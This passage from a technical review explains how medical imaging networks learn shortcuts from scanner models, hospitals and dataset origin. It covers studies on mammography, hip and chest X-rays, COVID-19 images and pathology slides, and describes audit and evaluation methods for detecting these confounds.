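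The AUC rose from 0.838 to 0.861 in the US and from 0.892 to 0.918 in the UK, while the pooled AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.920. A developer choosing between the two networks by pooled AUC would have picked the one that was worse in both countries. The US improvement alone could be due to chance, since there were 102 cancers and the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.792 to 0.878 and 0.818 to 0.898). The much smaller gap between the subsets is harder to explain by chance.

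The same data contained another shortcut: the technicians' markers in the corner of some mammograms, which show the side and angle of the view. In the US set, 2.6% of images without markers came from an exam with cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with them. A network trained only on the markers, with all breast tissue erased, had an AUC of 0.691 on US exams and 0.542 on UK ones. Tsue and colleagues removed everything outside the breast before training all their other networks.

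Exam type was harder to deal with. Cancer was about ten times as common in US diagnostic exams as in screening exams (10.2% against 0.9%). After equal sampling by country, the AUC was 0.861 on US screening exams and 0.862 on diagnostic exams, but 0.903 on both together, the same paradox within one hospital. Dropping diagnostic exams from the training data removed 42% of the cancers but raised the US screening AUC to 0.882. However, the AUC on diagnostic exams fell to 0.809.

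Whether exam type should count as a shortcut is debatable. Women sent for a diagnostic exam are more likely to have cancer in any clinic, so a network that recognises such exams has learned a real association. The correlation between country and cancer, by contrast, came from how researchers assembled the collections and would not appear in any clinic.

Equal sampling also needs both normal and abnormal exams from every source. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of which radiologists had marked as suspicious. They added abnormal cases from one American and one Chinese public collection, but no normal exams from either. They then took a network already trained on mammograms and trained only a new final layer. The AUC on a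 fixed set of Newfoundland exams was 0.737 without the extra cases and between 0.620 and 0.644 with them.

In that training set, every image from outside Newfoundland was abnormal, so an outside origin gave away the label. A separate test showed that the network's features identified an image's source almost perfectly, even though all the images were preprocessed identically. The network may therefore have learned a shortcut, but that doesn't explain all the results. If it had learned only to call outside images abnormal, it should have done extremely well on a test set that mixed outside cancers with normal Newfoundland exams. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tried such sets and saw only modest gains, never enough to beat the original network. The outside cases also differed in other ways, since the American collection consists of scanned film and both outside collections chose their cases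 by biopsy, whereas the Newfoundland labels are based on a radiologist's suspicion.

### Hologic Selenia and Selenia Dimensions

All the exams in Tsue and colleagues' test set came from two models by one manufacturer, the Hologic Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions. Sorting the data by manufacturer would therefore have shown no imbalance whatsoever. By scanner model, the screening exams look like this, with AUCs for the final network (sampled equally by country and trained only on screening exams):

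| Test exams | Selenia: cancers / exams | Selenia: AUC | Dimensions: cancers / exams | Dimensions: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 14 / 4,008 (0.3%) | 0.925 | 88 / 7,585 (1.2%) | 0.860 |
| UK | 534 / 1,793 (29.8%) | 0.919 | 56 / 87 (64.4%) | 0.882 |
| Both together | 548 / 5,801 (9.4%) | | 144 / 7,672 (1.9%) | |

Within each country, cancer is more common in exams from the Dimensions. In the pooled data, it is five times as common in exams from the older Selenia, because almost all the British exams came from that model. An analyst who compared cancer rates by scanner without separating the countries would have found a bias in the wrong direction.

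Correcting for country by drawing equally from the two countries reversed the overall correlation between scanner model and cancer. Among the screening exams used for training, the Dimensions scanner accounted for 23% of the cancers and 60% of the cancer-free exams. Equal sampling changed those shares to about 47% and 35%, which left the Dimensions associated with cancer.

The final network's scores fit that pattern, with exams from the Dimensions generally scoring higher than exams from the Selenia. The AUC was 0.083 higher in the US and 0.102 higher in the UK when the cancers came from the Dimensions and the cancer-free exams from the Selenia than when the scanners were reversed. A network trained to tell the two scanner models apart from the images had an AUC of 0.978, and a linear classifier using the cancer network's features had an AUC of 0.680. A hospital that replaced a Selenia with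 a Dimensions and kept its old threshold could expect the software to flag more healthy women.

The AUC paradox did not appear this time, as the pooled US AUC of 0.882 lies between the AUCs for the two scanners. Tsue and colleagues suggest that this may be because one scanner in each country had few exams, and the formula supports that explanation. Pairs that benefit from the bias made up 77% of all pairs in the comparison by country, but only 30% in the comparison by scanner model in the US and 9% in the UK. An analyst who checked only whether the pooled AUC was higher than the AUC for each scanner would have missed the scanner bias.

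These gaps are much less certain than the one for country. The US test set has only 14 cancers from the Selenia, and the UK test set has only 31 cancer-free exams from the Dimensions, so each conflicting subset depends on one of those small groups. Tsue and colleagues did not try to balance the scanner models because the training set had only 143 American cancers from the Selenia. Sampling them as often as the rest would have shown the network the same few tumours over and over.

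Whiterabbit AI, which develops breast-screening software, funded the study. The results don't make the company's own network look good, so commercial bias is less of a concern than it would be in a study reporting high accuracy. The more important limit is that all the training and test exams came from the same two sources, so nobody knows whether equal sampling would help at a third hospital.

### Auditing the dataset before training

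Three of the four checks use a trained network or its scores. Drenkow and colleagues developed a more general audit, G-AUDIT, that needs no diagnostic model. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for images, to text and tables of patient data, and gives every recorded attribute two numbers.

Utility measures how much an attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

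utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures its uncertainty in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the example with prevalences of 80% and 20%, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the scanner reduces that to 0.72 bits, so the utility is 0.28. G-AUDIT also adjusts this number for chance and for how many values the attribute can take. In the pooled mammogram test set, knowing the country removes just over a third of the uncertainty about cancer.

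Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The auditor divides the dataset into several parts, trains a network on all but one to predict the attribute, and tests it on the part left out, repeating this until every image has a prediction. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true values. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both numbers are high. A network that sees only the image can't use the scanner as a shortcut if the scanner leaves no trace in the image or if that trace is unrelated to the label.

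If cancer is more common on scanner A, a network could guess the scanner partly by spotting tumours, which would distort the measure of detectability. When the label is a fact about the patient, such as a biopsy result, G-AUDIT avoids this by training one network on the diseased cases and another on the healthy ones. Tsue and colleagues' image classifiers had no such safeguard. But when the label comes from someone reading the image, the auditor shouldn't separate the cases. Both the image and the attribute may then influence the label, so looking only at cases with the same label can create a link between image and attribute that doesn't otherwise exist.

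Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's height and width have no medical meaning, but they can indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The original dimensions remained detectable even after the researchers resized every image to the same size. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of a clinic for patients at high risk of skin cancer and a general dermatology clinic that used different cameras.

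To find out what a utility as small as 0.05 could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily detected artificial mark to the images and varied how closely it matched the label. They then tested the trained networks on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark's utility matched that measured for year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since few clinics would have an exactly reversed correlation, but it shows that a weak association can substantially reduce a network's performance.

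They also warn that the numbers aren't comparable between datasets, so no fixed cut-off separates safe attributes from dangerous ones. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), researchers at the company Qanary, do use a fixed cut-off in *Label leakage through file headers*. Their rule is to halt a project if information with no diagnostic content predicts the label with an AUC of 0.60 or more. In the Chinese public collection that Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used, the prefix of the patient number alone predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.775, because one part of the collection consists of cancers sorted by molecular type.

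The mammogram data show that a fixed cut-off can miss a scanner effect. On Tsue and colleagues' training exams, a rule based only on the scanner model would have an AUC of 0.58 in the US and 0.54 in the UK. Both values would pass the cut-off, yet the final network still gave higher scores to exams from the Dimensions scanner. A rule based only on country of origin would fail by a wide margin.

Toufah and colleagues found another gap in their method. After they restricted the Chinese collection to the part with both benign and malignant cases, it passed their tests of image size and texture, but the patient's serial number predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.99. A network given only images can't read the serial number, so this matters only if the images also changed with the numbering, for example because the machine or its settings changed. In G-AUDIT's terms, the serial number has very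 high utility and unknown detectability.

All these audits can test only attributes that someone has recorded. The UK audit of mammography settings found that the processing version may be missing from the DICOM header or stored in a private field, and none of these tests would detect a shortcut based on it. G-AUDIT also can't tell a shortcut from a genuine risk factor. A patient's age predicts skin cancer for medical reasons, for example, and only someone who knows the disease can decide whether a network should use it.

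## Hip and chest X-rays: when the machine stands in for the patient's route through hospital

In the pooled mammograms, country predicted cancer because researchers had combined two collections with very different shares of cancers. A similar correlation can arise within a single hospital. Staff use portable X-ray units for patients too ill to leave the ward, and other machines for emergency patients who have fallen or outpatients with long-standing pain. Patients X-rayed on one machine are therefore sicker than those X-rayed on another, even if both machines give equally good images. A model could then use any mark that distinguishes the machines, such as the lettering in a corner, as a shortcut for predicting disease.

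Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested how much a network relied on such information. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 devices from Fujifilm, GE, Konica and Philips. About 3% showed a fracture.

### What a network could read from a hip X-ray

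The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and turned it into 2,048 numbers, using a network that others had trained on everyday photographs. They condensed these numbers into ten principal components, the combinations that capture the most variation between images, and fitted a simple statistical model to the ten. The scanner explained 59% of the variation in the first component and was the best predictor of eight of the ten.

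They then fitted 20 of these models, each to predict a different fact from the image. One predicted fracture, five predicted facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 predicted facts about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the department, the scanner, the technician and the date. All 20 did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. (The two scanner tests were easier than they sound, because the models only had to choose between the two most common values.)

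A model that used only facts about the hospital's handling of the case, known when the X-ray was taken, also predicted fracture, with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image didn't improve the AUC.

### How to build a matched test set

These results show that the network could have used the scanner and the patient's route as shortcuts, but not that it did. To find out, Badgeley and colleagues tested the fracture model on patients for whom those facts no longer predicted fracture. An analyst can build such a matched test set as follows:

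1. Keep every diseased case in the original test set. Here that meant 207 X-rays with a fracture.
2. Choose the variables to match on and fill in missing values.
3. Measure how much each diseased case differs from each healthy one. Badgeley and colleagues used Gower's distance. For a number such as age, it takes the difference between two patients and divides it by the variable's range. For a category such as scanner, it counts 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. The distance is the average over all the variables.
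4. For each diseased case, pick the closest healthy case and remove it from the pool, so that no healthy case appears twice.
5. Check that the matched variables no longer differ between diseased and healthy cases.
6. Run the trained model on the new set without retraining it.

Suppose an analyst matches patients on age, sex, scanner and recent falls, and ages in the data span 80 years. An 80-year-old woman who broke her hip in a fall was X-rayed on scanner A. A 76-year-old woman who also fell but was X-rayed on scanner B is at a distance of (0.05 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.26. A 60-year-old woman who fell and was X-rayed on scanner A is at a distance of (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.06, so the analyst picks her. With 15 variables instead of four, a different scanner would add only 0.07 to the distance, and small differences in other variables could outweigh it. An analyst who cares mainly about the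 scanner should probably require an exact match on it.

Matching cut the test set from 5,970 X-rays to 411 by discarding 96% of the fracture-free images. The researchers kept all the fractures, which limited the loss of precision, but the width of the 95% confidence interval for the AUC still grew from 0.07 to 0.12. Fractures make up 50% of the matched set, compared with 3% of the full set, so the matched set can't be used to estimate what share of the model's alarms would be right in a clinic.

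### Same fractures, more false alarms

Badgeley and colleagues built three matched sets, each matched on more variables than the last, and one set with randomly chosen healthy cases for comparison. The sensitivities and specificities below come from their 2018 preprint of the study.

| Test set | X-rays | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 0.78 | 74% | 74% |
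| Random healthy cases | 416 | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

On the last set, the model was no better than chance (its confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58). Its sensitivity barely changed across the five sets, because they all contain the same 207 fractures and the thresholds were nearly identical. Only the healthy patients differed, and in the last set they resembled the fracture patients in age, symptoms and route through the hospital. The model flagged 128 of those 204 healthy patients as having fractures.

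Matching on age and sex, which many developers would consider careful, hardly changed the AUC. Like the bias-conflicting subset in the mammogram study, a matched set stops a shortcut from helping, but it does this for many variables at once.

The study doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the scanner. Badgeley and colleagues didn't match any set on the scanner alone, and their hospital variables also included the department and the priority of the order. Even the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be partly a scanner effect, since matching on patients' symptoms also evened out the odds of fracture on the two most-used machines. The researchers suggest this happened because hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different machines.

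The model was also weak. Its input was small images reduced to ten components that mostly described the scanner, and it was trained on only 572 fractures. Software had inferred its labels from radiologists' notes, counting a fracture anywhere in the image. A better model, a hip fracture detector that Gale and colleagues trained in Adelaide, Australia, passed the same test. It was trained on twice as many images, from emergency patients of whom 12% had a fracture. It first located the hip joint, then examined that region at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Its AUC was 0.99 on both random and matched test sets. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but a model that relied mainly on the patient's route would be unlikely to score 0.99 on it.

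A model that infers the patient's route from the image can also lead the doctor using it to count that route twice. Suppose arriving through the emergency department triples the odds of a fracture, and the network's score already reflects this. A doctor who takes the score as a reading of the bone alone, then adjusts for the patient's arrival, will triple the odds twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the other facts about the patient as independent. Its AUC was 0.90, against 0.91 for a model that considered all the facts together, so it ranked patients only slightly worse. The effect on the predicted probabilities could be larger, but they didn't report it.

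### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Some of the same researchers had already found the problem in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable units used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the difference in prevalence came from the labels.

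A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set from the two hospitals, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A rule that ignored the image and used only the disease prevalence at each hospital had a pooled AUC of 0.861, so knowing the hospital inflated the pooled figure, as knowing the country did for the mammograms. The network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, which is no worse than at either hospital where it had trained, although Zech and colleagues stressed the drop from the pooled figure.

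They then varied the correlation on purpose. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with the overall prevalence fixed at 5%:

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC, both sources pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

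As the link between hospital and disease grew stronger, the network scored better on the pooled data and worse on the Indiana data. The Indiana figures are based on only 39 cases of pneumonia and their confidence intervals overlap, but all four unbalanced networks scored worse there than the balanced one.

The case closest to a pure scanner effect was within Mount Sinai, where a network distinguished portable images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The researchers later discovered that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive lettering, differences unrelated to image quality. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the manufacturer predicted disease, but only weakly. Because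 93% of these portable images came from the wards, a rule based only on the department would have an AUC of about 0.51. The shortcut would be more useful to a network at a hospital that split its patients more evenly between machines.

Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed images only when they reviewed the X-rays by hand. Software can now do some of that work. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a free tool that computes statistics on a large dataset and flags images for a person to review before training starts.

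### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few X-rays of infected patients and added healthy cases from older collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed this approach by combining 112,120 negative images from the NIH with 408 images from a public collection, mostly of COVID-19 cases and some cropped from journal figures. They assembled a second dataset that looked safer because its positives and negatives came from two collections in the same Spanish region.

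Networks trained on either dataset were nearly perfect on new images from the same dataset and much worse on images from the other. In DeGrave and colleagues' two comparisons, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 and from 0.995 to 0.70. The drop was as large for simpler networks. It was also as large when the positive test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so the gap is unlikely to have come from patients whose X-rays looked normal.

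A matched test set can't be built from data like these, because if all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, no positive case has a negative from the same source to match it with. Training a network to ignore the source would also make it ignore the disease, because the two labels are the same. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that corrections that work for weaker associations fail when the association is perfect. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

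Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. In the Spanish data, 58% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, compared with 5% of the negative ones. Radiographers usually take this view when a patient is too ill to stand against the detector, so it is linked to the patient's condition in any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the view on outside images too, so a model that used it might keep its accuracy there without detecting the disease. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) had tried to correct for this by training a pneumonia model to ignore the view, and that model did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one.

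### Finding a shortcut in the image

DeGrave and colleagues also made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to a network's prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the image's corners, the diaphragm or the technicians' side markers.

They checked the maps by editing images, in one case swapping the side markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative image. It fell only from 99.99% to 98.7% for the positive image, so the network also relied on other features there. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four changed the prediction as much as the marker did.

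Inspecting maps one image at a time doesn't show how often a network uses a shortcut. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR that gives an answer for a whole dataset. It needs three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict the same disease from balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each model, OSCAR divides the saliency maps into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes the median rank of each region over all test images. This gives three lists of ranks, u for the audited model, v for the attribute model and w for the balanced one. One of its main measures is a partial correlation:

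shortcut alignment = correlation between (u − the part of u that w predicts) and (v − the part of v that w predicts)

A high value means the audited model favours the same regions as the attribute model, beyond what the disease explains. Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on celebrity photographs (hair colour and gender), chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs and sex) and brain MRI (Alzheimer's disease and sex). The measures rose as the correlation in the training data got stronger. None of the tests used the scanner as the attribute.

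Taking a median over all images can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them, such as a marker that appears only on one hospital's X-rays. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues calculated the alignment separately for each image, then grouped images with similar patterns. Across five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and pathology slides, they found several patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates. An auditor could therefore start with the groups that had the most errors. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the disease regions generally reduced the gaps in accuracy between groups of images.

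Their maps need careful reading because a region counts towards the shortcut whether both models rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower. The two methods also need a known attribute and a balanced training set, which the developers of the COVID-19 models didn't have.

### Can a map show a cue that covers the whole image?

Saliency maps are bad at showing the grain that a scanner leaves in an image, because the grain is everywhere, including on the lungs or the bone. With the method that DeGrave and colleagues used, the contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for a set of reference images. Suppose a side marker of 200 pixels and the grain of a whole 224 × 224 image each add 5 to that output. The marker's pixels contribute 0.025 each on average and the grain's pixels 0.0001, so the marker looks 250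 times as bright although the two matter equally. If the network relies on the grain mainly within the lungs, the map highlights the lungs, just as it would for a network that had found pneumonia.

Such cues may be common. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough for their network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This overstates how widely the cue was spread, because the network's features for each region also draw on the surrounding area, so one metal marker could influence many regions. Still, cropping the corners would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital.

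OSCAR can show that a shortcut is diffuse, which a single map can't, but it ranks locations in the image, so it can't identify whether the cue is grain, sharpness or contrast. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative images resemble positive ones and vice versa. These networks can change the whole image at once, and they altered the lungs, the markers and the brightness of the borders. A person comparing the two versions could still miss a slight change in grain.

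A more direct approach is to test for a specific image-wide cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network separates a dataset's positive images from its negative ones with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the property is a possible shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. A sharpness detector wouldn't necessarily respond to a scanner's noise texture, which would need its own detector.

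## Pathology slides: the same tissue scanned on different machines

Matching made the healthy hip patients resemble those with fractures, but it couldn't separate the scanner's effect from the other differences between them. Pathology allows a cleaner comparison, because a hospital can scan the same slide on several machines without exposing anyone to radiation. To diagnose a tumour, a laboratory mounts a thin section of tissue on a glass slide and stains it, usually purple and pink with haematoxylin and eosin. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification. When several machines scan one slide, the tissue, stain and diagnosis stay the same, so any difference between the images comes from the scanners. In an ordinary comparison between hospitals, the patients, laboratory, staining recipe and scanner all differ, and any of them could explain a loss of accuracy.

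### Fourteen tumours on three scanners

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, took eight cases of each of 14 diagnoses, covering sarcomas (rare cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tumours that resemble them. They scanned the 112 slides, all stained at the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England, on Leica Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3D-Histech machines. This gave 335 images because one 3D-Histech scan was missing.

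Their classifiers used pathology foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many slides. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a much smaller classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from it. Four of the six models (Path Foundation, UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5 and Virchow) produce an embedding for each small tile of a slide, while TITAN and PRISM produce one for the whole slide. The baseline was ResNet50, an older type of network that had not been trained on pathology slides beforehand.

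For each model, Chai and colleagues trained three classifiers on the same slides, one for each scanner's images, and tested them on 280 slides from the same hospital, scanned on the Aperio. Overall, the classifiers did best when their training images also came from the Aperio. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 were noticeably less accurate when trained on Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech images, while TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed accurate whichever scanner the training images came from. Path Foundation is in neither group. The paper's abstract still lists Virchow among the most robust models, probably because it was robust to differences in staining.

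The experiment had no test images from the other two scanners. A Hamamatsu-trained classifier may have done worse because the test images looked unfamiliar, or because Hamamatsu images are harder to learn from. The head CT experiment could separate these explanations better because it tested each network on both makes.

### Can 112 cases rank the models?

An accuracy of 85% measured on 280 slides has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a ranking based on small differences between models could be due to chance.

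The choice of training cases adds further uncertainty, which a larger test set wouldn't reduce. With eight cases per diagnosis, one unusual tumour makes up an eighth of a classifier's training data for that disease. Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of cases. TITAN exceeded 75% with a single case per diagnosis, while the other models did poorly with one and mostly passed 80% with eight. Repeating the experiment with several different sets of eight would have shown how much the models' ranking depends on the choice of cases.

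The training and test slides may also overlap. Most of the 112 cases came from the collection that supplied the test slides, and Chai and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the test cases. If the cases were selected at random, about 20 of them would be in the test set. The Aperio-trained classifier would then have seen those exact images in training, while the other two would have seen different scans of the same slides. That would exaggerate the advantage of training and testing on the same scanner.

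The results therefore support the claim that changing scanners can reduce accuracy, and they suggest that the size of the drop depends on the model. They don't establish how the models rank in robustness.

Chai and colleagues also call the scanner a dominant source of lost accuracy, but in another of their experiments accuracy fell substantially without a change of scanner. They trained classifiers on 835 slides stained at their own hospital and tested them on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions, all scanned on Aperio machines. Accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 93% on slides from their own hospital to 87% on the multi-hospital set for TITAN, from 91% to 74% for CONCH-v1.5, and from 82% to 47% for ResNet50. Adding 121 slides from the multi-hospital collection to the training set significantly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet50, but not the other three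 models.

Chai and colleagues sent sections of one tumour per diagnosis to 30 hospital laboratories for staining, then scanned the returned slides on all three machines. The colours in the images grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory. UNI-v2's embeddings also split each diagnosis into three clusters that matched the scanners, but it was one of the two models that kept their accuracy. Models could not use the scanner as a shortcut to the diagnosis, because every scanner had the same mix of diagnoses.

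### Stable AUC, shifting scores

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), a larger rescan study, examined the scores as well as the ranking of patients. The team scanned 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, on five machines: two from Grundium, one from Philips and two Hamamatsu machines of the same model. They trained classifiers for tumour grade and routine biomarkers on a separate American collection, using 14 feature extractors, and applied them to all 1,920 images.

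The AUC stayed largely the same from scanner to scanner, but the predicted probabilities shifted. The GE-trained head CT networks had the same problem on Siemens scans, where they still ranked cases well but the threshold no longer worked. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) notes that sensitivity at a fixed threshold changes with the scanner as a result. An analyst can measure the shift on rescanned slides by comparing each slide's scores across scanners, without knowing the diagnosis.

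No model was reliably robust, and neither model size nor the amount of training data explained the differences. Models trained on images together with text seemed to have an advantage. But CONCH-v1.5, which is one of them, was among the models that lost accuracy in the sarcoma experiment, which is another reason to distrust rankings from any one study.

### Recognising the hospital

Most pathology research relies on collections in which each slide was scanned once. The best known is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), to which more than 140 institutions contributed. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital submitted a TCGA slide, separately for six types of cancer. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given only patients' clinical data averaged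 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of this. After standard methods for evening out stain colours, the average AUC was still above 0.85 for every cancer.

Networks can tell slides apart by very small differences in colour and brightness. In a simulation with slides from a single hospital, Howard and colleagues raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of 69 slides by up to 5%. Networks then identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, or 0.934 after conversion to greyscale.

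*Biased data, biased AI* reports a similar result on 8,579 TCGA slides, where one network's features identified the institution with more than 86% accuracy. That network had been trained to recognise cancer types on TCGA images, so some of this accuracy may come from hospitals having submitted different cancers. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each cancer separately.

Neither study can show how much of the hospital's signature comes from its scanner. Howard and colleagues suspected that staining was the main cause but accepted that scanning and image compression could contribute. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes TCGA's digitisation as centralised. If so, the hospitals' own scanners can't have contributed much.

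### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Whatever its cause, the signature inflates test results if hospitals also differ in how common the disease or mutation being predicted is. Researchers often test models by cross-validation, in which each part of the data (a fold) serves once as the test set. If slides from one hospital fall into several folds, a network can learn that hospital's look in training and use it to predict the disease or mutation in the test.

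Howard and colleagues instead put all of a hospital's slides into a single fold. The difficulty is that a random division of hospitals might leave one fold with most of the positive cases. They therefore chose the assignment that minimises

error = sum over folds and classes of (cases of the class in the fold − cases of the class overall ÷ number of folds)²

Suppose four hospitals have 30, 10, 20 and 20 patients with a mutation, and 10, 30, 20 and 20 without. With two folds, each should ideally have 40 patients with the mutation and 40 without. Pairing the first hospital with the second achieves this, for an error of 0. Pairing the first with the third puts 50 patients with the mutation and 30 without in one fold, and the reverse in the other, for an error of 400. For real data with many hospitals, an optimisation program searches for the best assignment of hospitals to folds. It found perfectly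 balanced folds for 32 of the 58 characteristics that Howard and colleagues studied. The serious imbalances were all in bowel cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

Keeping each hospital's slides entirely in either the training or the test set lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069. Ordinary cross-validation suggested that networks could predict 56 of the 58 characteristics, but 20 of those were no longer detectable when the hospitals were separated this way. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, practically chance. Characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable.

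This remedy corrects only the accuracy estimate. A network trained on the final dataset can still learn the hospitals' signatures, so the training data also need reweighting or other treatment. The method can be too strict, because it discards a real biological association if only one hospital's patients show it.

### PathoROB and its robustness index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, built a benchmark called PathoROB to measure how strongly foundation models represent the hospital compared with the biology. It covers 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types, from 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, looks at which tiles have the most similar embeddings:

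robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts pairs of neighbours with the same class but from different centres, and OS counts pairs with different classes from the same centre. The index is SO / (SO + OS), so 60 SO pairs and 20 OS pairs give 0.75. At 0.5, class and centre have equal influence on which tiles are neighbours. At 1, no neighbouring tiles from the same centre differ in class.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models. Models trained on more data tended to have a higher index (a correlation of 0.69), which seems to conflict with Thiringer and colleagues' finding that scale didn't explain robustness. The two studies measured different things, since PathoROB's centres differ in staining and tissue preparation as well as scanners. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows that in one of PathoROB's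 datasets, one hospital's tiles are markedly more purple than another's.

*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that features represent the centre and scanner more prominently than the biology. An index of 0.877 doesn't fit that description, at least for the best models. But features with a good index can still contain information about the centre. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that every model's features could be used to identify which centre most tiles came from.

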